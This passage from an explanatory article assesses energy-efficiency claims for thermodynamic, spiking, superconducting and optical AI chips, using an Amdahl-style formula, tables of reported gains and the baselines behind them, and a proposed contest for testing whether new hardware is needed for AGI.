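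Thermodynamic chips use noise to compute. One kind consists of "p-bits", circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1. Each p-bit's neighbours push it towards one value or the other. If the total push is I, the p-bit is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−I)), which is 50% with no push and about 88% with a push of 2. Designers choose the connections so that the most frequent patterns are useful, such as plausible images. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes a version with continuous values, in which a physical system turns noise into structured data as it evolves. A GPU generating an image, by contrast, has to calculate the random numbers and every step of removing the noise.

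Reading a precise answer from such a chip takes time, because the answer is often an average over many random states. With M independent readings of a p-bit, the typical error is up to 0.5/√M, so reducing it to one percentage point can take 2,500 readings. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes a design whose simpler circuits come with a similar delay. It represents a number by the share of 1s in a random stream of bits, so a single logic gate can multiply two numbers. Compared with another superconducting design, it needs about a thousandth as much traffic to outside memory but takes longer to produce each image. The comparison doesn't show how either design would perform against a GPU once refrigeration is included.

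### The gain for the whole system

A device that is 100 times as efficient rarely makes a whole computer 100 times as efficient. Suppose a share f of the system's energy goes on work that the new device can take over, and the device cuts that energy by a factor s. The remaining share, 1 − f, stays as it was. The system then uses (1 − f) + f/s of its original energy, so the total gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

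If f is 0.6 and s is 100, this is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. The same formula applied to speed is called Amdahl's law.

| Share of energy the device takes over | Device 10 times better | 100 times better | 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

The total gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), so when f is 0.6, improving the device from 100-fold to 10,000-fold raises the total gain only from about 2.46 to 2.50. The formula assumes that the device requires no extra energy elsewhere in the system. If converters use a tenth of the original energy, the gain for f = 0.6 and s = 100 falls from about 2.46 to 1.98.

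In the image generator described in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026), a physical system of 4,096 interacting elements settles into a state, and a small neural network, the decoder, turns that state into a picture. The calculated energy for one image is 5.9 microjoules if the decoder runs on an in-memory chip, but on the order of a millijoule if it runs on a GPU. At one millijoule, the physical system would account for less than 0.6% of the energy, so making it more efficient would save almost no energy. The version with the GPU decoder still compares well with most of the conventional generators, but the team measured their energy use on an Nvidia L40S GPU and calculated the new system's from a hardware design.

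Larger claims depend even more on what the analyst counts. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic device could recognise a handwritten digit with less than a ten-millionth of the energy of a digital chip, "if realized in hardware". In that comparison, the digital chip uses about 20 nanojoules, at one picojoule per multiplication. If the thermodynamic device needed a converter to read each of its ten outputs, and each converter used one picojoule, the converters would use 10 picojoules in total and the advantage would fall from a factor of more than 10 million to about 2,000. That would still be an excellent result, but almost all of the energy would go to the converters, which are ordinary circuits.

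### What the comparisons measure

The table lists the gains that designers of new chips report, what they compared their chips with, and how they obtained their own figures.

| Device | Reported gain | Compared with | Basis for the new device's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjic | 12 to about 10,000 times the energy efficiency | Titan Xp GPU, one input at a time | Measured for small networks, simulated for large ones |
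| Taichi | Up to 100 or 1,000 times the energy efficiency | "Current AI chips" | Experiments, counting the optical chip only |
| Image generator with 4,096 elements | Orders of magnitude less energy than most GPU methods | L40S GPU | Hardware design |
| Digit recogniser | Over 10 million times less energy | Assumed cost of digital arithmetic | Theoretical estimate |
| Superconducting generator | About 1,000 times less memory traffic | Another superconducting design | Hardware design |

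The largest gains come from simulations of devices that nobody has built. For example, *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which chips made of p-bits use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy, and its own demonstrations all run in software. Simulation is a sensible way to decide what to build, but it leaves out faulty devices and unexpected heat unless someone thinks to include them.

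*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) is more useful because it reports power measurements for a working language model. Loihi 2 is Intel's spiking research chip. The model has 370 million weights, roughly one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3, and its design avoids the matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. They estimated the energy from one chip, then measured all 24 together.

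Their formulas show why this machine writes text more slowly than it reads it. The 24 chips work like an assembly line. While the model reads a prompt, the words are already known, so every chip can work on a different one. When the model writes, it can't start on the next word until the current one has passed through all 24 chips. Each word therefore takes at least 24 times as long to write as to read, and most of the chips sit idle. Spiking chips use little power when idle, which limits the wasted energy. These measurements cover inference only.

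The ordinary chip in a comparison has to be measured as carefully as the new one. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) measures how much energy the GPU board draws for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes. It tests three models on two recent Nvidia systems, the GH200 and GB300, and varies the length of the preceding text and the number of requests the GPU handles together. GPUs use less energy per token when they handle many requests at once, so a new chip may easily beat a GPU serving one user but lose to the same GPU serving a hundred. The measurements cover only the GPU board, so a buyer would also have to add the energy used by the rest of the server and the cooling, for both chips.

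Most of a new chip's apparent advantage can come from comparing it with a weak baseline. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares two kinds of probabilistic hardware with a GPU at producing random numbers. Earlier publications suggested that a GPU makes 50 to 300 billion a second while drawing 200 to 400 watts. The team wrote the fastest GPU version they could and measured a trillion a second at 280 watts on an A100, a GPU from 2020. Each random number took 0.28 nanojoules, whereas the published figures imply 0.7 to 8. If the paper had used those figures as its baseline, the new hardware would have looked about 2.4 to 29 times more energy-efficient relative to the GPU than it did.

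Specifications allow only a rough comparison between chips, but they suggest much smaller gains than the simulations do. Katti and colleagues list 15 TOPS/W for Loihi 2, about 2.7 times the H100's figure. Matching the H100's peak speed would take 117 Loihi 2 chips, which would draw 264 watts in total, not counting the power used for communication. What counts as an "operation" also varies between chips. It might be the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers or the arrival of one spike. None of these ratings measures how well a chip performs any task.

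### Surveys and the problem of training

Surveys of the field often repeat much larger numbers. Shankar and colleagues, who wrote their survey for a university course in computational neuroscience, say that Loihi 2 can use up to 100 times less power on some workloads and that IBM's NorthPole was about 25 times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs at recognising images. Some of their details are unreliable, such as the figure of about 250 million transistors for NorthPole, whose predecessor TrueNorth already had 5.4 billion. They also list combining spikes with large pretrained models as an unsolved problem, so savings on other workloads are not evidence about spiking language models.

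In the review by Katti and colleagues, Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation came up earlier, makes an even bolder claim: replacing much of a transformer's arithmetic with spikes and lookup tables would cut the computation 10,000-fold. According to the same review, such a saving might matter less than it seems to because most brain-like processors still depend on training elsewhere, as TrueNorth did, although Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) also describes both on-chip learning and training elsewhere, and names unreliable components, especially memristors, as a bottleneck.

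Suppose inference takes 60% of a model's lifetime energy and training takes 40%. If training stays on GPUs, a 10,000-fold saving on inference reduces the total only 2.5-fold. The saving also doesn't help a developer who can't afford to train the model, and that limit matters more for claims about AGI.

Tsinghua University reports that the Taichi group has since developed a way to train optical networks using light. If the method works on large models, it would remove one of the main objections to optical chips.

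Katti and colleagues expect brain-like and analogue chips to become 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as the ordinary chips of 2020 over the next 10 to 20 years. If the efficiency of ordinary chips doubled every two years, it would rise 32-fold in ten, so this forecast is impressive only if ordinary chips stop improving. Katti and colleagues expect that to happen because conventional circuits are approaching a minimum of about 0.1 picojoules per operation. But their own figure for Loihi 2, which uses ordinary digital transistors, works out at 0.07 picojoules. Either the minimum is lower than they suggest or the two figures count different operations.

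They don't expect data centres to install brain-like chips next to GPUs soon, because the chips lack the necessary software and can't process large groups of requests efficiently. They see a better market in robots and sensors.

### The case for brain-like hardware

The best argument for these chips is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and so proves that a physical system can have general intelligence at that power. According to Katti and colleagues, the brain's grey matter uses only about 3 of those watts, and it uses roughly 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation. This supports designs that move data as little as possible.

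The brain's efficiency doesn't show which of its features a chip should copy. Patel and colleagues report that researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of one human neuron. A neuron on a spiking chip usually does little more than keep a running total of its inputs that decays over time, so a chip with as many neurons as the brain would not match the brain's computation. Katti and colleagues call the brain's power use a useful benchmark but "not a strict target", because a chip with the same number of neurons and synapses and the same power use might still not match the brain's mental ability.

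Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, offered a different argument in 2022, which he called mortal computation. An ordinary program is immortal in that its weights can run on any suitable machine, so they survive when one breaks. This requires every chip to behave identically, which takes precise parts and extra power. Hinton proposed letting each chip learn to use its own imperfect analogue circuits. The parts could then be cheap and use very little power, but the weights would be useless on any other chip. What a chip had learned would be lost when it failed, unless it had already taught another chip, as one person teaches another.

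Mortal chips would save energy, but what one learned could not easily be copied to another. A company can train one digital model and load it onto a million robots, but it would have to train a million mortal chips separately. By 2023 Hinton himself was emphasising this advantage of digital models. Many copies can train on different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing their weights, which makes them much better than people at pooling knowledge. If AGI needs a vast amount of training, that ability could matter more than saving electricity.

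Brain-like chips might also make it easier for machines to learn while they work. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop, notes that a language model's weights stay fixed during use, whereas brains store new memories every day. Some spiking chips can adjust a connection using only local information. Under one common rule, a connection strengthens if its input fires just before the neuron does and weakens if the input fires just after.

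The usual training method, backpropagation, is difficult to carry out on an analogue chip. It sends errors backwards through the network using the exact weights of the forward connections, and nobody knows those weights exactly on such a chip. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews possible replacements. One, feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights adapt until these errors become useful, and the method has worked on various tasks. Etter still regards backpropagation as the best method available, and says that nobody yet knows the brain's precise learning rule. Researchers can also try rules like feedback alignment on GPUs, so a better rule would help the case for new hardware only if it was too slow or too expensive to run on GPUs.

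Robots are the most promising use, because they can't group requests and have to react quickly on battery power. Katti and colleagues mention a small drone that Intel's first Loihi chip guided from camera to motors, and a SpiNNaker system that recognised routes through vegetation with a method based on ant navigation. By the same whole-system formula, if a bicycle's motors draw 90 watts and its computer 10, a computer that used no power would save only 10%. But weight is critical in an insect-sized drone, which might be able to fly only with a lighter, more efficient computer.

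Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Every generally intelligent creature we know of has a body, but they all evolved, so they are weak evidence about machines built in other ways. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated systems as embodied, so a program that controlled a simulated body on a GPU would qualify. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't support a claim that AGI needs a special chip.

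### A test for the AGI claim

If a new chip uses a hundredth of the electricity a GPU needs to recognise the same images, it is more efficient. To support a claim about AGI, its makers would need to show an ability that ordinary chips can't match at equal cost. Lasting learning would be a good ability to test, because it is general and today's systems do it badly.

For example, two teams could each get $100,000 to build a system that learns 200 unfamiliar tasks in sequence, without storing data from earlier tasks to train on again. The tasks would stay secret until the contest began, and the winner would be the system that remembered the most at the end. The budget would have to cover chips at a realistic price, electricity and all training, including any done on GPUs beforehand. The GPU team should be free to use any method, including a simulation of its rival's learning rule, because otherwise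 the contest might only show that one team had a better learning method, rather than better hardware.

If the GPU team did equally well, the new chip would have no advantage on this ability. If the team needed $2 million to do so, the result would support a speed-up claim and count against a necessity claim. If the team still failed with 1,000 times the budget, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder, the necessity claim would deserve serious attention for the first time. Laboratories with no stake in the chip would then have to buy it and repeat the result, and GPU programmers would need a year or two to try to match it.
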